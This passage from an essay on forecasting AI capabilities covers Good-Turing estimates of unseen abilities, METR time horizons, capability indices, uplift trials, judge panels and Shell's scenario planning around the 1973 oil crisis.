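| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model | 1,395 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 |

Changing the subject made almost no difference to the number of task families, while changing the scientist more than doubled it. Claude also proposed stranger tasks, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The count therefore depends much more on the scientist's imagination than on the subject's abilities. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists. This should help, but models trained on much the same human writing will share many blind spots.

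The objection is weaker for capacities that can be described without a name. A program can set a task that no existing word covers, and the scientist model can easily write thousands of these programs. In Ulrich Witt's terms, the model both turns the handles of the machine in *Gulliver's Travels* and looks for phrases that make sense. The subject model may also succeed at an odd collection of tasks for a reason that the stated capability does not explain. The search would then have supplied examples from which a person might form a new concept.

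These experiments all tested a model alone on short text tasks. Testing human-AI systems the same way would require people to attempt the tasks with the model, which would cost far more than 10 cents per task.

### The chance that the next use will be new

A company can also use what people already do with its system to estimate how often kinds of ability it hasn't seen will appear. Suppose it takes a random sample of 1,000 uses, sorts them by the kind of ability involved, and finds 40 kinds that appear exactly once. The chance that the next use will show a kind not yet in the sample is about 40 in 1,000, or 4%.

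The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. To see why it works, we can remove one use from the sample. That use would look new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if none of them were of the same kind, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 uses.

More formally, let $p_i$ be the probability that a use is of kind i, let N be the size of the sample, and let $f_1$ be the number of kinds that appear once. On average,

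$$\frac{f_1}{N} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}, \qquad \text{chance that the next use is new} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N}.$$

Each term in one sum differs from its counterpart in the other only by a factor of $(1-p_i)$, which is close to 1 for any rare kind. The company doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) notes that the error bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 1,000 uses the bound is about 3 percentage points, so the company should not treat the difference between 4% and 5% as meaningful.

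The 4% is also a combined figure for all the missing kinds. A kind that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000, but it would appear about a hundred times in the next million.

### How many new kinds a second sample would show

If 4% of the next 1,000 uses were new, the company might expect 40 new kinds. This is too many, because some of the new uses will be of the same kind as each other. In 1956, Good and G. H. Toulmin worked out the correction. Write $f_2$ for the number of kinds that appear exactly twice, $f_3$ for those that appear three times, and so on. A second sample of the same size should show about

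$$f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \dots$$

new kinds.

The alternating signs come from a short calculation. Suppose kind i turns up $\lambda_i$ times per sample on average, at random. The first sample misses it with probability $e^{-\lambda_i}$, and the second contains it with probability $1-e^{-\lambda_i}$. The expected number of kinds that are missing from the first and present in the second is

$$\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i}\right) = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(\lambda_i - \frac{\lambda_i^2}{2!} + \frac{\lambda_i^3}{3!} - \dots\right).$$

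The probability that kind $i$ appears exactly $r$ times in a sample is $e^{-\lambda_i}\lambda_i^r/r!$, so summing each term in the series over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that appear exactly $r$ times.

Suppose the company's sample has 40 kinds that appear once, 15 twice, 8 three times, 5 four times, 3 five times, 2 six times and 1 seven times. A few common kinds make up the remaining uses, and their terms cancel. The forecast is

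$$40 - 15 + 8 - 5 + 3 - 2 + 1 = 30$$

new kinds.

Looking further ahead is much harder. For a second sample t times as large as the first, each term gains a factor of $t^r$, which gives $tf_1 - t^2f_2 + t^3f_3 - \dots$. With $t = 3$, the running total for the company's data goes from 120 to −15, 201, −204, 525, −933 and 1,254, and the terms for the common kinds are astronomically large. Statisticians therefore use smoothed versions, which shrink the later terms. One of them gives $f_s$ the weight

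$$h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\!\left(\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \geq s\right),$$

where the last factor is the probability of at least s successes in k trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. The analyst chooses k, and kinds that appear more than k times drop out. With $t = 3$ and $k = 6$, the weights are about 2.5, −4.2, 4.6, −3.0, 1.1 and −0.2, and the forecast is about 60 new kinds in the next 3,000 uses. This is a believable number, since new kinds should become rarer as people find more of them.

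### Theorems that a model knows but has not listed

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used the smoothed formula to estimate how much knowledge language models contain but have not expressed. A model asked repeatedly to list theorems often names Pythagoras's but may not produce rarer ones even in hundreds of attempts.

For each of nine models, they asked for 20 theorems at a time, 30,000 times over. They discarded any answer they could not find on Wikipedia or in two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then counted how often each theorem appeared and estimated how many more would turn up in a sample 100 times as large. They did the same for human diseases, with 3,000 requests for 50 names each. Their main measure is the seen-knowledge ratio,

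$$\text{SKR} = \frac{N_{\text{seen}}}{N_{\text{seen}} + \hat{N}_{\text{unseen}}},$$

the share of the estimated total that the model has already produced.

GPT-4o named 702 theorems, 59% of the estimated 1,189 it knew. The older ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems, 868, but knew fewer by the same kind of estimate, 1,064, so it named 82%. The largest version of Llama 3 in the test named 1,777 diseases, only 23% of its estimated total. Other tasks covered biomedical search and open-ended invention. Li and colleagues say the share named is typically 20–50%, but it ranges from 10% to 100% across all the tasks.

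They checked the method by hiding part of the data. For example, they used a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the other three quarters would contain, and the predictions were close. But this tests the method only on samples up to three times as large as the first, and the published totals are for samples 100 times as large. Alon Orlitsky and colleagues, whose version of the formula the method uses, proved in 2016 that no method can reliably predict much beyond a multiple of roughly the logarithm of the sample size. For 600,000 answers, that multiple is about 13, give or take a constant factor.

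Li and colleagues defend the choice of 100 partly by pointing out that the estimates stop growing at around 80. The formula would make the estimates level off with any data. As t grows, the weights for $k = 6$ approach 6, −15, 20, −15, 6 and −1, so the forecast for the company's 1,000 uses could never exceed 116 new kinds, even if thousands existed.

Some of the results also contradict each other. The estimated totals for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash both have higher estimated totals for theorems alone than for a category that includes theorems, lemmas, laws and nine other types of result. Three such contradictions in 18 comparisons suggest that the totals are rough and that small differences between models mean little.

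The check against databases is a more basic problem for anyone looking for unnamed abilities. If a model stated a true theorem that nobody had recorded, the method would discard it as made up. Li and colleagues say their method suits knowledge that people can count and verify by name, and they doubt a machine could reliably identify something as loosely defined as a proof technique.

In one task that needed no database, they asked each model 1,000 times to name a possible application of language models, and counted two answers as the same if software rated the texts as similar enough. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 21 different applications, with an estimated total of 37, and Mistral 7B gave 658, with an estimated total of 3,155. Both models were listing uses of the same technology, so the totals describe how varied each model's answers are, not how many uses the technology has.

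### What NOVA proves about searching

Avestimehr and colleagues model a search in which an AI system generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. The system then trains on the accepted candidates and generates more. They prove that the system will eventually find everything in a finite domain if it never forgets a discovery and keeps giving each missing item enough chances to appear, and if the verifier never accepts a false item and has at least some minimum chance of accepting a correct one.

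They also prove several ways in which the search can fail. The simplest is an exploration barrier. Let $Q_0$ be the probabilities with which the original model generates each candidate, $\mathcal{K}$ the set of correct items, and $\mathcal{K}^+_\infty$ everything the system ever discovers. If retraining never makes an impossible candidate possible, then

$$\mathcal{K}^+_\infty \subseteq \text{supp}(Q_0) \cap \mathcal{K},$$

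where supp means the candidates with a probability above zero. In other words, the system can find only what it could have generated at the start. For a language model this excludes very little in theory, because it gives almost any string of words some tiny probability. Like the imagined printout of every English text, the set of possible candidates is far too large to search. The researchers accept this, and say that the practical limit is what the model can generate with the computing power available.

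Training on early successes can also make undiscovered proofs harder to find. If each round of training makes a known proof about 10% more likely relative to an undiscovered one, then after 50 rounds the undiscovered proof's relative chance falls to less than 1% of what it was ($e^{-5} \approx 0.007$), and the system may never find it. Pulling the system's probabilities back towards a fixed, broad distribution after each round can prevent this.

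The ratio of errors to discoveries rises as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose half of the candidates are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. When 10% of the candidates are both correct and new, 1,000 candidates yield about 90 discoveries and 5 errors. Once that share falls to 0.1%, 1,000 candidates yield about one discovery and still 5 errors. A company searching for rare abilities should expect the same problem if its automatic scorer sets the bar slightly too low.

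Later discoveries also take more searching. If the probabilities of the items fall off as $1/j^{\alpha}$, where j is an item's rank and α is above 1, the amount of searching needed for D discoveries grows as $D^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as much searching.

Human experts can help by steering the model towards candidates it would almost never generate. This has been proved, but it is true almost by definition, because the proof assumes that the guidance makes new correct candidates possible while keeping the old ones. It still gives a reason to expect a person and a model together to find things the model would not find alone.

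None of these theorems settles whether an AI system can form a new concept. Avestimehr and colleagues treat discoveries as separate items in a set that exists from the beginning, and acknowledge that this leaves out conceptual reframing. Their model could include Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field as one item to find, but it can't represent how the theory changed what physicists were looking for.

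### From a sample to a forecast

To use the Good-Turing estimate, the company has to sample the same system in the same way throughout, and somebody has to be able to tell when two uses differ in kind. The company doesn't have to name or describe the missing kinds.

The 4% applies only to the next use of the present system. A forecaster usually wants to know about next year, when the company will have released a new model and its users will have learned new habits. Both will change the probabilities $p_i$, raising some from zero. For the next release, the company's record of how often its lists missed the most important use is better evidence, even if it covers only six releases.

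The estimate also assumes that each use is an independent draw. But users copy one another, and if somebody posts a clever method online, a kind that would have appeared once may appear fifty times. That lowers $f_1$ even if people are inventing new kinds as fast as ever. The company can reduce this problem by sampling one use per customer and counting uses copied from the same post as one.

"New" in this estimate means absent from the sample. Avestimehr and colleagues point out that something absent from the sample may still have been found before. If all 40 rare kinds were already in last year's records, the estimate would still be 4%, but the company would have learned little about unforeseen abilities. It can instead check the 1,000 uses against its full records and calculate the share that appear in neither the records nor the list.

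How the company decides which uses count as the same kind affects the result more than any of this, just as the wording of a list affects its catch-all. If the company files every use under "writing text" or "writing code", nothing appears only once and the estimate is zero. If it treats every use as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. If a reviewer mistakenly gives 20 uses of common kinds a separate label each, $f_1$ rises from 40 to 60 and the estimate from 4% to 6%.

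People can often make these judgements before they have a name for what they are judging. A biologist who finds two unfamiliar beetles can see that they belong to different species without knowing what either is called. A reviewer who has never heard of in-context learning could notice that some users paste in worked examples and others do not. The method can therefore count capacities that people can describe without a name. It fails when the reviewer needs a missing concept to see that two uses differ. Chemists lacked such a concept for argon, which they had counted as part of the nitrogen in air for a century.

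Before using the estimate, the company could have two reviewers independently sort the same 1,000 uses into kinds. If one finds 40 kinds that appear once and the other finds 90, the chance that the next use is of a new kind is roughly 4% to 9%, depending on what counts as a kind. A manager who has assigned unlisted uses of the present system a probability of only 1% should then either raise that number or explain why both reviewers divided the uses too finely.

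## Wording forecasts so that they do not need the missing concept

A company that counts unfamiliar uses learns how often something new turns up, but not how much it will matter. To forecast that, it needs questions about the size of a change that people can answer without knowing its form. These can be about a measured result, an index built from many tests, the difference AI makes to a group of people, or a later panel's verdict. Older forecasts show what forecasters miss when their wording depends on the ideas of their time.

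### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% averaged 2 or lower, which counted as a pass. Cheap high-capacity communication around the world got one of the best ratings, and human hibernation got one of the worst.

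Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They called 25 other, "less likely" innovations even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have put the items on the main list above 83%. Nobody asked other experts about the same items in 1967, so we can't tell how hard the list was.

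Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Yet the economist John Kay thinks electronics is the one area where somebody projecting past trends from 1966 would have expected too little. Both can be true because the panel scored only the forecasts on the list. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best-rated items, and it would have been just as correct if businesses had used computers only for payroll.

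Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* repeats the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's distinction between inventions people had long expected and inventions nobody had imagined, such as X-rays. Galileo could have imagined a helicopter, but a radar installation would have baffled him. Clarke's expected inventions include telephones and submarines, but also invisibility and telepathy, so having a concept for something does not show that anyone can build it.

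Kahn and Wiener could have covered more developments by wording their forecasts more vaguely, and some were already vague. The judges agreed closely about satellites broadcasting directly to homes but much less about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", a description that fits almost any exercise class.

### The 2021 contest on test scores

Test scores avoid that vagueness. In August 2021, computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group offered prizes for predicting the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level.

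The forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the program. Steinhardt had also paid a team with a good record to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

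The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score on record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

The forecasters had to predict only how much a program would improve, not how. Steinhardt's own forecast for 2023 shows that someone can predict the amount well while missing one of the causes. He published a list of likely improvements alongside his numerical forecast, and later noticed that he had forgotten to include newer models training on more data. The MATH result still fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, close to the middle (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023).

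What a score measures can change even if the question's wording doesn't. The competitions that MATH's problems come from ban calculators, and the forecast questions were written on the assumption that programs would not have one either. In the discussion under *AI forecasting two years in*, one reader pointed out that GPT-4 had since scored 84.3% with a tool for writing and running code, which one version of the question did not rule out. Another replied that a program with a powerful calculator can try 1,000 possible answers until one works, so the score no longer measures problem-solving. A forecast about human-AI systems should allow the tool, because people will use whatever tools they have, but a forecast about a model's mathematical reasoning probably shouldn't.

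### Measuring tasks by human time

AI systems also quickly reach the top scores on such tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast how AI systems will score in 2035 on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written those tests yet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addresses this by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them.

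*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
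2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the same model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Both times measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

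*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

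The reason is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Suppose a model completes 60% of the tasks that take 16 hours, and β is again 0.6. Its horizon is then

$$h = 16 \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.6} \approx 31 \text{ hours}.$$

If it completes 70% of them, the horizon is about 66 hours. Ten percentage points is about three of the 31 long tasks, so luck on a few tasks could double the estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also matter more for long horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

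Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the horizon to make a forecast that needs no list of abilities. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months later, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

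On 20 November 2026, METR published new readings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand from the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have a horizon of about a work week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that means 40 hours, it matches Cotra's 80th percentile exactly, but the tasks differ from the ones she had in mind, so someone has to decide whether it counts.

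### What the time horizon leaves out

A person with no idea what AI systems will do in 2028 can still forecast that they will complete half of a set of 200-hour tasks, but the forecast does not show which tasks those will be. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks also differ from most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, repeats the differences that METR itself acknowledges, including that a program must be able to score the answers, that the tasks involve no other agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to the scale itself, because the time a person needs for a task may poorly predict how difficult it is for a machine. METR's November tasks partly address these concerns. In one, models had to design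 new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The method may also explain some of the trend's smoothness. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes this curve, a new model that solves just one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with people's success rate instead of a fixed 50%, and finds a much steeper rise. A question about "the time horizon" therefore has to specify the success rate and the curve as well as the tasks.

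OpenAI's records of its own research give much lower numbers. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at which the agents succeed half the time is therefore probably two or three hours, far short of a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from similar figures that the well-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work.

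He is right that they measure different things, but the gap overstates the disagreement. METR times people who are new to a task, who take longer than an employee who knows the project. OpenAI's staff may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% at writing code to run models. OpenAI's type of figure is the better guide for an employer planning next month's work, while METR's fixed tasks are better for comparing one year with another.

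Some outcome measures leave the method open. Since May 2024, volunteers in the "NanoGPT speedrun" have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR uses this contest to find the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. METR estimated the human cost at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed. For the six models it tested, the matching budget was between $0 and $3,300.

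A training method that nobody has thought of yet would count in this contest as soon as it saved time. Training time would also measure what a person and a model achieve together. But a forecaster still has to choose the task, and people may stop caring how quickly small language models can be trained.

### Combining many tests into one index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It does this with a curve much like METR's. Each model m has a capability $C_m$, each benchmark b has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and a computer searches for the values that best fit the scores:

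$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

Suppose all slopes are 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. If its successor is 14 points more capable, the scores should rise to 97% and 60%. The score on the easier benchmark then has little room left to rise, but the harder one can still measure progress. Because some models have taken both, the index can replace the easier benchmark with the harder one. A forecaster can therefore predict the index for 2028 without knowing which benchmarks people will use by then.

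She can't say what a given rise in the index would allow anyone to do. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every C and D and halving every slope would predict the same scores. A rise may also come from one kind of skill. If most of the new benchmarks test programming, the index gradually becomes a measure of programming under the same name. The index also won't show capacities that people and models have only together, which most benchmarks miss.

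Companies have begun to keep their own versions. OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Anthropic's version has grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

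An index's trend also depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors), Zvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The steeper line appears only when the company's unreleased models are included. A question about such an index should specify the publisher, the edition and whether unreleased models count.

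### Testing people with and without AI

An uplift trial includes the person. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI system, then compare the average results:

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without AI}}.$$

Forecasters have to choose the result Y in advance, but they don't have to know how participants will use the AI to get it. If a participant invents a way of working that has no name, any benefit shows up in Y.

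In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology lab work. The main endpoint was completing the whole series of tasks, which 5.2% of those with AI did, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group.

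The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make this work easy for most beginners, but much weaker evidence about exceptional ones. If one novice in a hundred could do something remarkable with AI, a group of 77 would contain no such person almost half the time ($0.99^{77} \approx 0.46$). One unusually well-placed engineer, Jarred Sumner, ported Bun, and an average over ordinary programmers might not have shown that this was possible.

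"What will this trial find if somebody repeats it in 2028?" is a clear forecast question. The result would reflect both better models and more skilful users, which is an advantage when forecasting human-AI capacities. But the comparison group is hard to keep fixed. Once search engines and office programs include AI, researchers will struggle to find people who work without it. A trial that compares new AI with old AI could show little uplift even if both groups do far more than anyone could in 2025.

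Companies often ask their staff instead. Anthropic's employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive, while The Indian Express reports that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both figures can be true, because someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments. OpenAI researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Neither company compared these people with similar people who had no AI.

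### Leaving the verdict to later judges

All these measures require someone to choose a result or a set of tests today. A forecaster can instead choose who will judge the outcome, and let them use the concepts they have by then. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts, does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do. It asks when most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists.

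Alan Turing similarly predicted that people would come to speak of machines as thinking, but he did not say whose speech would count. Using a panel specifies whose judgment counts. The panel can also judge a capacity whose concept people lack today but could learn, because someone may have taught the panelists that concept before they vote.

The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the judges as well as the machines. Panelists could answer "yes" because AI has improved or because they use the word more loosely, and they could answer "no" because they raise their standards each time a machine meets them. New members may also bring different standards. Albright's eight judges differed greatly in how many of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts they thought had come true, even though they had lived through the period they were judging.

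Something similar happened with a threshold that Anthropic set for itself. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have specific safeguards in place by the time its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this point. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company and estimated that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi records that Cotra thought METR's report showed Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

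Some of this difference may be due to the two months between the judgements. But the wording also leaves open how to measure a "year of progress" and how much of the extra speed has to come from AI. METR's best guess was about 80%. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this guess. Later judges need access to the evidence as well as better concepts.

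Metaculus, a public forecasting website, leaves much less to judgement in its question about "weakly general AI". A single system has to pass for human in a typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn an old Atari game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. But these criteria reflect what AI researchers cared about when the question was written. A system could meet all four without seeming general to anyone, or could take over most office work and still fail because it hadn't learned the game.

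Criteria that seem fixed can also turn out to be ambiguous. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she decided this prediction had clearly failed, then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Definitions can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two median dates from one 2023 survey of researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous survey, and forecasts under Metaculus's criteria had also moved earlier. The direction of change therefore depends less on wording than the dates do.

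### One question in four forms

Suppose a software company wants to know whether, by the end of 2028, small groups of people working with AI will do things in software that the company has not planned for. It could ask any of these questions.

| Form | Question | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Before 2029, will a team of at most three people move a program of at least 5 million lines to another programming language within 30 days, with every original test unchanged and passing? | Nobody may want to convert such a program, or the important change may be in some other kind of work |
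| Index | Will the highest score on Epoch's index at the end of 2028 be at least 28 points above the highest at the end of 2026, with both scores from the same edition and only public models counted? | Models may improve without changing what people do with them |
| Uplift | In a trial in late 2028, with 640 programmers assigned at random to work with or without AI for a week, will at least twice as large a share of the AI group finish a set project? | Nobody may pay for the trial, or the other group may use AI secretly |
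| Later judges | In January 2029, will at least 8 of 15 software engineers, drawn by lot, say that the most important new use of AI in their field is missing from the company's 2026 list? | The engineers may read the list too generously or too strictly |

The outcome question is the most useful if the company sells conversions, since a "yes" would affect its business whatever method the team used. The index question is the cheapest to settle, because someone else publishes the number. Its threshold of 28 points is two more years of progress at Epoch's recent rate, so a "yes" would mean only that progress had not slowed. The trial would cost about $3.8 million in wages alone, for 640 programmers working a 40-hour week at $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun.

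The question for later judges is the only one about the missing concept itself. It also has the most obvious starting probability, which is the share of past releases in which the company's list missed the most important use. The company should ask the engineers to name the most important use before they see the list, so that the list doesn't influence their choice. It should also write down now an example of a use that each entry on the list covers and one that it doesn't.

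The company would learn most by asking several of these questions together. If the index rises by 40 points but no small team converts a large program, something other than the models is probably holding people back, such as a lack of automatic tests like the ones Sumner had. If the index barely rises but the engineers name a use that nobody listed, people have found a new use for models much like the ones they already had.

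## How scenario planning deals with futures that planners do not perceive

A company can ask a well-worded question, get a sensible probability and still ignore it because it doesn't fit the managers' idea of how their business works. Pierre Wack thought this was the main obstacle to looking ahead. From 1971 to 1981 he led the study of the business environment in the planning department of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where he used scenarios to change what managers noticed. Later planners turned scenario planning into a standard procedure. Some now use it to look for possibilities nobody has thought of, though it works better on possibilities that people could describe but don't take seriously.

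### The managers' microcosm

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that every manager acts on a mental model of the world built from experience. He called this model the "microcosm" and the real world the "macrocosm". A manager shows good judgment while the two match. Once the world changes, the same experience misleads him, and even an accurate report may not help because he interprets it with the old model. Wack at first wanted to write scenarios that would not embarrass him when he later compared them with events. He came to think that scenarios succeed only if managers question and rebuild their own models.

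Several failures led him to this view. At Shell's French company, he and his colleagues borrowed the idea of scenarios from Herman Kahn, who co-wrote the list of a hundred innovations for the year 2000. They combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. These were useless for decisions because they only combined things everybody already knew were uncertain. Four scenarios for the whole of Shell in 1971 had the same fault. The managers who saw them were used to uncertainty, since they often had to decide whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on looking for oil. But for those decisions geologists could give them theories and comparable sites to reason with, and the scenarios gave them nothing similar.

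Wack looked for that structure in "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose effects have not yet appeared. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people know that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares five or six days later. For oil, his team studied the producing countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than its government could usefully spend, so it would have good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink, so it would want higher prices rather than higher output. Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year. After this work, a large rise in the oil price no longer looked like one possibility among many.

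### What the 1973 oil crisis shows

In September 1972, Wack's team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. In one family, the oil supply broke down in 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement. In the other, the oil business carried on much as before, and the team included this family mainly to show how much would have to go right for that to happen.

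One of these reassuring scenarios required three unlikely things to happen together. Companies would have to find enormous new reserves, producing countries would have to pump as much oil as consumers wanted, and there could be no wars or accidents, because nobody would have spare capacity to make up for lost output. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding enough oil in any one province. If there had been four independent provinces, the chance of finding enough in all of them would have been $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%.

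The managers appreciated the presentations, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. For the 1973 scenarios, his team therefore treated the disruption as certain and left only its date and size open. They also addressed each group's own worries, telling exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions and refiners that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the disruption by 5 and 15 years, so that managers could work out how much they would regret having prepared too early.

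That October, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and prices rose steeply. In his article, Wack credits the scenarios with preparing Shell's managers for the crisis, though not for its timing.

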